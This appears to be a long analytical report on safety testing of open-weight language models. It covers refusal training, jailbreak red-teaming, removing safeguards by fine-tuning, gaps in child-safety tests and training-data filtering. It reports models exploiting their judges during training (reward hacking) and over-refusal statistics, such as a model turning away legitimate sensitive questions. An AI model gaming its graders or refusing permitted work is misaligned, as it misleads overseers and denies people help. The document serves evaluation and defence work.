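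Removing the images spares the children in them from further use of their abuse, and that alone justifies doing it. The model may still be able to produce new ones by combining things it has learned from lawful pictures. Under Thorn's principles, developers should therefore also keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in training.

The benefit is also hard to preserve after release. According to the British factsheet, offenders take off-the-shelf models and train them further on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of one child, and some sell the results to other offenders. Even thorough cleaning of the original data can't prevent this further training. Some models in circulation never had clean data, and Tech Policy Press reports that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included images of real abuse.

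### What Reflection and Thinking Machines published

Reflection gives no score for Beam on any of its sexual exploitation topics. The law can't fully explain this omission, since a refusal rate contains no illegal material and Reflection publishes refusal rates for biological and chemical weapons. It does publish a rate for non-sexual harm to children, which includes isolating a child, abusive discipline, concealing abuse and non-sexual trafficking. Beam refused or redirected 87.5% of harmful requests in this category, ranking second among 13 open-weight models.

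The table gives this score and the adult sexual content score for seven of the models. The adult category also covers sexual content where a person's age is ambiguous, so it comes closest to the missing result.

| Model | Non-sexual harm to children: refused or redirected | Adult sexual content: refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| Beam | 87.5% | 96.0% |
| Inkling | 85.0% | 87.5% |
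| gpt-oss-120b | 83.6% | 90.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.0% | 52.5% |

The small differences among the top scores don't mean much. Judging from Reflection's description, the category's 100 conversations contain roughly 70 to 150 harmful messages, so chance alone could move a score by about six points in either direction. The gap between Beam and DeepSeek V4 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

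Reflection counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even a vague one that leaves out the harmful details, and it counts clarifying questions as failures too. Beam's score therefore doesn't mean that it gave dangerous help one time in eight. Grading the remaining answers by how much they would help an offender would be more informative.

Beam scored 90.6% on another of Reflection's categories, which has "Grooming" in its name. The category covers controlling or trapping another person of any age in an abusive situation, and does not test whether Beam would help someone groom a child.

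Reflection also tested how Beam uses software tools when a malicious user keeps pressing it. The tests covered 11 kinds of harm, including non-sexual harm to children, and Beam went along with the harmful goal in 14.5% of runs. Five other models did better, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4.4%. Reflection doesn't report results for each kind of harm. Gray Swan's automated attacker found weaknesses in other areas that the fixed conversations missed, but none of its listed scenarios covered child safety.

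Among harmless requests, the most relevant are those in the "gray area", legitimate questions that touch on a sensitive subject. Beam complied with 70.8% of these across all 15 categories. If its rate was similar on child safety, it would have turned away or redirected more than a quarter of the parents, teachers and victims who asked such questions. Reflection may have a figure for child safety alone, but hasn't published it.

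Handshake AI's child-safety tests of Inkling were grouped under vulnerable users, which suggests they covered a child or a distressed person talking to the model. Checking whether the model would help an adult abuse a child requires different tests. Scale AI's search for general policy violations may have included these, but Thinking Machines doesn't say so, and it gives no child-safety figures from either company. Thinking Machines also tested its helpful-only variants on weapons and hacking, but not child safety. Testing whether those variants would give grooming advice would produce only text, not images, but even keeping that text could be illegal in Britain.

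### Where the harm is recorded

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos increased the most. The IWF found 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and the British factsheet puts the 2025 total at 3,443. About 65% of the 2025 videos were in the most severe category under UK law.

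Still images have increased sharply since then. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The headline's 40% compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025.

These figures count what the IWF's analysts found, not everything that exists, so a single large collection or a better search can raise the total. They also don't identify the model that made each image, but other evidence points to altered open-weight models. Casper and colleagues say modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making this material, and the factsheet mentions a web page with links to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

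Children are also reporting more images of themselves that they believe are fake. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some may involve ordinary editing software. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* reports that the IWF has responded by asking companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release. That request is difficult to meet in full without a legal way to run the most direct test.

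Beam, Inkling, gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are language models, so testing them for child safety reveals almost nothing about the image and video generators behind these figures. It was reasonable for the developers to test their own products, but a reader who sees "child safety" among the areas a campaign covered could easily think it addressed the main problem with open weights.

A language model could still contribute to that problem by advising someone who wants to alter an image generator. Britain's new Act extends the ban on written abuse advice to cover advice on creating abuse images, because such guides already circulate among offenders. Reflection's list of topics doesn't include requests for this kind of help, but the list isn't presented as complete, so Reflection may have tested them anyway. Such a test would be useful to report because testers could count refusals without producing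 any image.

### Why a capability threshold doesn't fit

Neither Reflection's framework nor Meta's gives child safety a risk rating, and it isn't obvious how they could. A threshold for weapons assumes that a model becomes dangerous when it has enough knowledge to bring an attacker much closer to success. Below that level, it can contain a good deal of biological knowledge without adding much risk. CSAM has no comparable gap between the model's output and the harm. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the harm is done as soon as the material exists, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it.

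The general skill at depicting people that makes an image model useful for other things is also enough to produce abuse images, so the ability isn't rare. A threshold low enough to catch every model that could do it might rule out most image models, while a higher one would treat some amount of abuse material as acceptable. Measuring uplift would be worse still, because it would mean asking one group of people to make the material with the model and another without it.

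The usual comparison with existing models is also less reassuring for child safety than for biological risks, where another source of the same information about a virus may change very little. Another image generator can still be used to produce pictures of a child whom nobody had targeted before.

Thresholds make more sense for grooming and extortion. These crimes take time and some skill at manipulating people, and a capable model could let one offender reach many more victims. Developers could lawfully measure related abilities, such as how well a model persuades adult volunteers, and set a threshold for them. None of the campaigns described here reports doing this for child safety.

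Another approach is to judge developers by the precautions they take. During debate on the British bill, Beeban Kidron and other members of the House of Lords proposed requiring online service providers to assess the risk that people would use their services to create abuse images. According to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a list of proposed amendments, providers covered by Britain's online safety law would have had to report any risk they found to Ofcom within two working days. Section 72 as passed contains no such duty. Because the proposal applied to services, it might not have covered a company that only publishes weights.

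Precautions do matter under the same Act for fake intimate images of adults. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for generating them, but a person can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent. A developer of open-weight image models could point to clean training data and careful testing, but a prosecutor could reply that publishing the weights let users remove every other safeguard. The Act doesn't specify which argument should prevail.

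## How do the findings change the model before release?

Reflection trained Beam on failures that its testers had found, tested it again and repeated the process. This made Beam more likely to refuse harmful requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. It also made later test results harder to interpret, because Beam had already been trained on similar material.

### From a failure to a training example

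Reflection trained Beam to reproduce the behavior of two other models, which it calls teachers. One specialised in coding, science and the use of software tools. The other, the safety teacher, learned to be accurate, helpful and safe, and received most of the safety training. Reflection had also filtered some unwanted material out of the original training text.

Training for the safety teacher started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection built up the safety examples in rounds. In each round it trained a model and looked for prompts that made the model help with something harmful or refuse something harmless. It then added those prompts to the training data for the next round.

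Each prompt also needed a good answer for the model to imitate. Reflection gave its written safety policy to a model, which wrote several answers to each prompt along with its reasoning. A judge model removed any answer that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers to weigh safety in general terms instead of reciting the policy. The safety teacher was trained on these answers without seeing the policy. This suits an open-weight model, because people who download Beam don't have to supply Reflection's policy when they use it.

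Suppose a tester got the murderer's name out of the detective-novel model through a long chat about the plot. The new training example would contain that chat but end with a polite refusal. Another example might contain a similar chat that ends with a harmless question and an ordinary answer. In some of Reflection's examples, an earlier reply has already given harmful help, and the model learns to stop helping at that point.

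Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the safety teacher's fine-tuning data. Their share of the text was even smaller, at 0.18%, because a refusal is much shorter than the solution to a long programming task.

### Rewarding refusal and help

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each task and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety tasks had a 5% weight in this stage, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. Most safety tasks were single questions, and the rest were longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks involving software tools. A judge gave credit for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones. When a jailbreak disguised a request, the judge also saw the undisguised version.

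Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows, which is why the fine-tuning came first. Reflection describes the process with an equation inspired by population genetics. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

*dL/dt ≈ 2c × g × p(1 − p)*

Here *p* is the share of the model's answers that show some behavior, such as refusing, and *L* is the log-odds of that behavior, which rises with *p*. *g* is how much better the behavior scores than the alternatives, and *c* is a constant for the training method. When half the answers are refusals, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. When 1% or 99% are refusals, it is about 0.01, so the log-odds change about 25 times more slowly. Fine-tuning therefore has to make refusals reasonably common before reinforcement learning can quickly make them more common. The equation also supports Reflection's decision to drop tasks that the fine-tuned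 model already handled reliably, since it would have learned little from them.

Reflection estimated the constant from one training run and used the approach to predict how much scores would improve in 318 runs. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

The mix of tasks also affects what the model learns. With five harmful tasks for every harmless one, a model that refused everything would pass five-sixths of the safety tasks, and a model that answered everything would pass one-sixth. When the model is unsure, it is therefore more likely to pass by refusing. The rest of the training partly counteracts this. For example, one of the graders for ordinary conversation penalised unwarranted refusals.

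### The price of refusal

During reinforcement learning, the safety teacher's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3%, while its rate of helping with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. When Reflection merged the two teachers into Beam, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 4.4% and the rate of help with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. These changes are relative to the previous rates, not in percentage points.

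The table gives estimated rates for the earlier stages, based on Beam's final scores on the in-house conversations. The estimates assume that each change is relative to the stage before it.

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests helped with |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| After merging (Beam) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

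On these estimates, reinforcement learning halved the safety teacher's failures on harmful requests, from about 14 in 100 to 7, but raised its failures to help with harmless requests from about 17 in 100 to 26. This trade could be reasonable if the prevented harms were grave and the refused questions trivial. It is worse for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because attackers can remove the refusals by retraining the model, while ordinary users still get them.

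Merging reversed more than half of the gain in refusals but restored most of the lost helpfulness. Compared with the fine-tuned model, Beam refuses about three more harmful requests per 100 and helps with one or two fewer harmless ones. Reflection saw the same reversal across several versions. A likely reason is that Beam was also learning from the other teacher, whose training rewarded finishing tasks.

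The size of the model also affects how often it refuses requests unnecessarily. When Reflection increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and training method, unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7% on an early version of its test suite, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. Presumably the larger model was better at distinguishing dangerous requests from those that only sounded dangerous, although the small drop in the pass rate suggests that it also became slightly more likely to answer in general.

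Beam makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests. It refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests, but only 83.4% of those with an ambiguous or seemingly innocent purpose. It helped with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests, but only 70.8% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. Training the model to refuse more often would make it comply with fewer harmful requests, but also refuse more legitimate ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the model has to get better at telling the two apart.

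Even the "clearly harmless" requests in this suite concern subjects such as weapons and abuse. To test more ordinary use, Reflection took 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam answered 94.7% of them, and the other 12 models answered between 93.6% and 96.5%. Its unnecessary refusals therefore seem to affect mainly people, such as nurses and security researchers, who have legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. This evidence is a little weaker because Reflection had also used WildChat prompts to train the safety teacher, so Beam's training had covered requests of this kind.

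Evaluators should report how often a model refuses dangerous tasks separately from how well it helps with legitimate ones. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6 scored higher on its biology benchmark than any other model it had tested. The score is a weighted sum of disguised dangerous tasks refused and routine research tasks completed. The result suggests that a developer can improve the overall balance, but a weighted sum can also rise when a model gets much better at one and slightly worse at the other. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* avoids this problem by scoring the two separately.

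### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, is a rare case in which the dates of a finding and its correction are public. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and tested three versions of the model. One had all the safeguards that customers would get, another had the separate biology filters switched off, and a helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither the filters nor the trained refusals for biology.

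With the filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in Advanced Screening Evasion, another SecureBio test on getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This reduces the immediate danger, but a user might be able to apply the same method to the original sequence.

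SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. With the filters off, the corrected model refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

In the version with full safeguards, filters had blocked every request from the start, so a customer would not have noticed that the model's own refusals were missing. SecureBio still considered the missing refusals its most consequential finding, because attackers might get around the filters and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. OpenAI describes its cyber safeguards as several layers (trained refusals, filters, and later detection and disruption of misuse), and if one is missing, the others have to catch everything.

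An open-weight model reaches its users without those other layers. If OpenAI had published the weights of the first version, anyone could have downloaded a model that refused about one in fifty of these requests. The model clearly had the ability, since the railfree version scored 69.8% on the same benchmark. Releasing a corrected version a week later would not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

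Beam had a similar gap, since it never refused the Screening Evasion task in ABC-Bench. Reflection published this result in November, after releasing the weights, so it is unclear whether Reflection knew about the gap in time to fix it.

After reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra had failed a benchmark, SecureBio retested the model on the same benchmark, so OpenAI knew what kind of request the model had to refuse. The successful retest shows that the model now refuses those requests, but SecureBio would need to test it on a different dangerous task to find out whether the correction extends further.

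### Suppliers of both training data and tests

A model trained on known failures may learn to recognise those prompts without learning the broader lesson. The risk is greater when the same organisations help with both training and testing, as Gray Swan and Handshake did for Beam. Gray Swan supplied jailbreaks and dangerous tool-use tasks for the reinforcement learning stage.

Reflection doesn't explicitly say why it kept the same partners. The *Beam Model Technical Report* comes closest to giving a reason when it says that testing continued throughout development so that failures from earlier rounds could be used in training. Keeping the same partners makes practical sense, because a tester who knows how a model failed can quickly check whether a fix worked, while a new company would need time to learn the policies and tools. But those advantages matter most during development, and Reflection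 could have brought in different testers for the final evaluation.

The in-house test suite has a related problem, even if Reflection kept every test conversation out of the training data. The judge in Beam's reinforcement learning used almost the same pass rule as the suite, so training rewarded Beam for nearly the same thing the suite measures. Reflection also ran the suite repeatedly during development to see which changes helped. The final score is therefore probably somewhat too high, because a version can do well partly by luck. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by about one percentage point, the highest score will be about one and a half points too high on average.

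Beam's training included clear examples of a model learning to exploit its judge. In one exercise, Reflection wanted the safety teacher to admit when it didn't know a fact. Reflection first rewarded confident and hedged answers differently, but the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording. Reflection then switched to a simpler reward, with full credit for a correct answer, half for declining to answer and none for a wrong one. In another exercise, which rewarded good conversation, an early version improved for a while, then collapsed as it learned to exploit the scoring.

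Reflection's main protection against this was to collect new human ratings of the latest model versions' answers every two weeks and use them to correct the automatic judges. This seems to have worked well for general conversation, where the automatic comparison predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of cases and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. Hired red-teamers could play the same role for safety, since they attacked successive versions of the model, but without their success rates outsiders can't tell whether later versions were harder to attack.

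Gray Swan also has a commercial conflict of interest. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises both red-teaming and a form of safety training that it says is harder to remove by fine-tuning. A company has a reason to want a model to do well if it supplied the training data, and a reason to find problems if it sells a remedy. There is no sign that either motive affected Beam's results, but an independent final tester would remove the doubt.

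SecureBio has published rules for such conflicts. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment but never accepts money that depends on the results, and it discloses in its public reports whether it received funding. Developers may not control its research. These rules help protect the tester's judgement, but they can't prevent a model from learning a test. To prevent that, the tester has to use material that wasn't used to develop the model.

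### Checking that a fix generalises

A held-out test uses items that the developer hasn't used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, where a model could memorise them. However, the attacks come from Gray Swan's public contests, and other Gray Swan material used to train a model may include similar ones. A stricter test of Beam would use attacks from people who had no part in its training, preferably including methods that its training data didn't cover.

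The test also needs new harmless requests. If it had only harmful ones, a model that learned to refuse everything would pass, and the fix would seem to generalise perfectly.

Old attacks are worth repeating because later training can undo a fix. SecureBio found a lapse of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra, which no longer refused requests that its predecessors had refused. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra to check that the model still resisted them, and also ran new automated attacks with its latest tools. Only new attacks can test a model for weaknesses its developer doesn't already know about.

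The best evidence on whether Beam's refusals carry over to new questions comes from BioTIER, a biology test from SecureBio, which Reflection doesn't name as a supplier of safety training data. On harmful biology requests, Beam scored about 19 points lower on BioTIER than on the in-house suite. This is probably because BioTIER is harder, not because Beam had learned its developer's own test, since other companies' models also scored lower on BioTIER. The drop was about 17 points for gpt-oss-120b and at least 27 for Inkling and Kimi K3. Among these models, only Muse Glimmer had a clearly smaller drop than Beam, at about 10 points. Beam's biology refusals therefore seem to carry over to new questions about as well as those of its competitors.

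The evidence is less encouraging when Beam uses software tools. Reflection placed the model at a fixed point in a task where the next step would be harmful. Beam never took that step, but it complied in 14.5% of longer runs with a persistent malicious user. Inkling also had a perfect score on the fixed test, but complied in 37% of the longer runs. The fixed scenarios were evidently too easy to show whether a fix was robust.

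A more convincing demonstration would test several versions of the model. New testers would attack each version without seeing the earlier findings, and the developer would publish how often they succeeded. If they succeeded less often with each version while the model still answered new harmless questions, the fixes would probably be preventing more than the original failures. Reflection may already have some of this data from the red-teamers it hired.

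Because the weights are open, anyone can test the exact files that Reflection released, including people with no connection to its suppliers. By contrast, the results in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from a checkpoint that SecureBio had been told was representative of the launch model.

Some of the failures testers found are still unfixed. Reflection describes the areas where Gray Swan's attacker usually succeeded as "where we are focused next", but that work won't change the Beam weights it has already released.

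## What happens to the results when the safeguards are removed?

A refusal rate describes a model only as its developer released it, so it no longer applies to a downloaded copy that someone has retrained to comply. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such retraining on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored above the human expert reference of about 20%.

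An attacker may not have to retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. OpenAI and Thinking Machines therefore tested altered versions of their own models before release.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the "High" level of OpenAI's risk framework, and whether the release would make open models significantly more capable in dangerous biology. A model is "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

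The framework tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI altered the model to test only the first two, because it judged gpt-oss too far below the High level in self-improvement for a little more training to matter. The first category includes chemistry, but all the ability tests OpenAI reported for it were about biology.

The study assumed an attacker with technical skill and a large budget who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. It then made one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and gave both a web browser. OpenAI has kept these versions private.

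The table compares the altered biology model with human experts and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. OpenAI used a helpful-only variant of o3, so refusals didn't lower its scores.

| Biology test | Expert reference | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
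| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above the first, below the second | One point above |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same skill, with unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so their numbers differ slightly. In the model card, o3 also leads on practical knowledge.

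SecureBio tested the altered model separately. On average, the model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's four knowledge tests. After also running design tasks and manual red-teaming, SecureBio judged the model less reliable than o3 overall.

OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but usually not by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and the differences on the long-form questions were small enough to be due to chance. It clearly beat all three only on TroubleshootingBench. On SecureBio's tests, it led DeepSeek by three to five points.

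This comparison was uneven. OpenAI altered only its own model, used jailbreaks to get around the other models' refusals, and gave those models no web browser in its own tests. These differences probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little. But OpenAI didn't alter the competing models, so the study doesn't show what an altered DeepSeek or Kimi model could do.

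Training the model for cyberattacks improved it much less than training it for biology. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model improved by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser, neither of which helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, and browsing helped the altered model make progress only 4% of the time.

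The model would need an estimated 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone looking for flaws in software on their own computer, but would probably attract attention on somebody else's network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. They say a real attacker might do better, for example by using more varied training material, building better supporting software or restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Their result is therefore a serious estimate of the worst case, but it can't be an upper limit.

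### What METR could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method before it ran the gpt-oss experiments. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR met the researchers and saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and records of tests on an altered version of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It later read the published gpt-oss results, but doesn't report examining the altered gpt-oss itself.

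METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI didn't ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, although METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

Within these limits, the review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI implemented five of the six, by METR's count. It fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' scores, added training material closer to that test, tested whether more computing power would help, explained its assumptions about attackers, and separated refusals from failures of ability. METR counts the sixth as partly addressed.

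The sixth, which may have been the most important, was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert reference on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. A High rating therefore seemed to depend heavily on one test. A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed.

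Keeping the test was reasonable, since novices using AI have struggled with practical laboratory work in trials. OpenAI's new TroubleshootingBench also supports the rating, because o3 again scores below the experts. But outsiders still can't tell how far below High either model was. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't reveal them, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. Readers can check that the altered gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was safe enough to use as the basis for comparison.

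METR also points to a case outside the study's assumptions. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which someone with far less skill could then misuse. A study of one attacker working alone misses successive improvements that many people make and share.

### Newer models

Stronger models soon followed the ones OpenAI used for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the study. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them already competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. By November 2026, Reflection was comparing Beam with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max.

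The cyber findings are especially out of date. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time poorly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these problems, and newer models work much better on long tasks. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated 32-step attack without any special training by the testers. OpenAI's results are still informative about gpt-oss, but they are no reason to think that an altered model from 2026 would stay below High.

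Thinking Machines, which released Inkling in July 2026, trained helpful-only variants of the full model and the smaller Inkling-Small. It ran its CBRN and cyber tests on them and concluded that they offered no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It didn't publish the scores, identify the tests or comparison models, or say whether it had also removed the comparison models' refusals.

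Thinking Machines' description also suggests that its attack was weaker than OpenAI's. The company trained the variants to comply with harmful requests, but doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. If it trained them only to comply, the test usefully shows the capabilities Inkling already had, but not those a determined attacker could add. Tests on a model alone also can't measure uplift.

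The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no test with the safeguards removed. The closest test covers compressed copies of Beam, which need less memory and which Reflection released alongside the full version. These refused or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the full model. Compression evidently had little effect on these rates, but it isn't intended to remove refusals, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to remove them.

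Removing the safeguards would probably change some of Beam's results much more than others. Beam refused only about one in twenty of the advanced biology questions and none of the Screening Evasion tasks, so those scores would change little. Its 64.6% refusal rate on BioTIER's dangerous prompts could fall almost to zero, as happened with gpt-oss, and the novices in Reflection's trial might have got more help without the safeguards. Reflection used all of these results to support its "Limited" rating for biological weapons.

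The rating might well stay the same after such a test, because attackers can alter Beam's competitors too, and most of those models refuse less often even before they are altered. But the test would have given Reflection direct evidence for the rating. Reflection has also worked with partners to make Beam easier to fine-tune, so altered copies are an intended result of the release.

### Why child safety is missing

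Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines reports testing an altered model on child sexual abuse. An obvious reason is that such a test could be a crime.

But the law is probably only one of the reasons. OpenAI's study tested whether an altered model would cross a threshold of ability, and OpenAI's framework has no such threshold for child safety. A language model also needs no rare knowledge to write abusive text, so developers can predict without a test that a version trained to comply with everything would almost certainly write it.

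They can't predict how well these refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. A company might retrain a model to write romantic fiction or play game characters, and weaken its child-safety refusals without noticing. To test for this, a developer could fine-tune its model for a few legitimate purposes like these, then repeat the text prompts it already considers lawful to use. The results would help honest companies, which make up most of those fine-tuning these models.

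### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

If anyone can train refusals away, a more durable approach may be to never teach the model the dangerous material. In the detective-novel example, the developer would leave the novels out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology related to weapons.

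Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small AI model then screened the rest for removal. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first. These documents made up 8.4% of the main training set and must have included a good deal of harmless biology.

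It was hard to measure what the models had learned. On the standard public test, where guessing should score 25%, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. More importantly, the filtered models still substantially resisted attempts to put the knowledge back after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, often far fewer.

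Filtering also held up under fine-tuning that wasn't meant to remove safeguards. Circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, worked well at first but quickly wore off when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same retraining, because the text didn't supply it. This is an advantage for an open-weight model, which thousands of people may fine-tune for their own purposes.

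O'Brien and colleagues don't call the models tamper-proof. They admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can do a little retraining can probably do a lot more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, but they didn't test this. They also taught the models false information about the subject, expecting this to make them more resistant, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

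The models were also much smaller than Beam, with 6.9 billion parameters compared with its 501 billion, and Reflection trained Beam on more than 40 times as much text. A filter that missed the same share of documents would leave far more of them in Beam's training set, and a larger model may need fewer examples to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether filtering would work at Beam's scale.

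Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than others. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If they are right, filtering should work much better against biological weapons than against grooming, which takes little specialised knowledge. Cyberattack probably falls in between. A developer can remove examples of malware, but a model that is good at programming and can keep working through long tasks will still have much of the ability a cyberattack requires.

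### The filters used for gpt-oss and Beam

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general capability and was trained on the full biology datasets. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no clear effect.

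This study and *Deep Ignorance* tested different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. A model that reads half as many documents about a subject can still learn it, since the same facts usually appear many times. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove nearly all of the relevant documents. The comparison with o4-mini doesn't show what effect the CBRN filters had, because OpenAI doesn't report on a version of gpt-oss trained without them.

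The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's training data, and that filters for individual harms will come in future models. In its section on cyber offense, however, the report says that Reflection did exclude material such as malware code and collections of exploits. It doesn't mention a filter for biological or chemical weapons, which fits with Beam's score on the human pathogen test, the highest of the 13 models.

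Neither company says how much dangerous material it removed. This is common. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Developers could publish the share of documents removed, and test scores for small models trained with and without the filter, without revealing much to an attacker.

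### Looking it up or working it out

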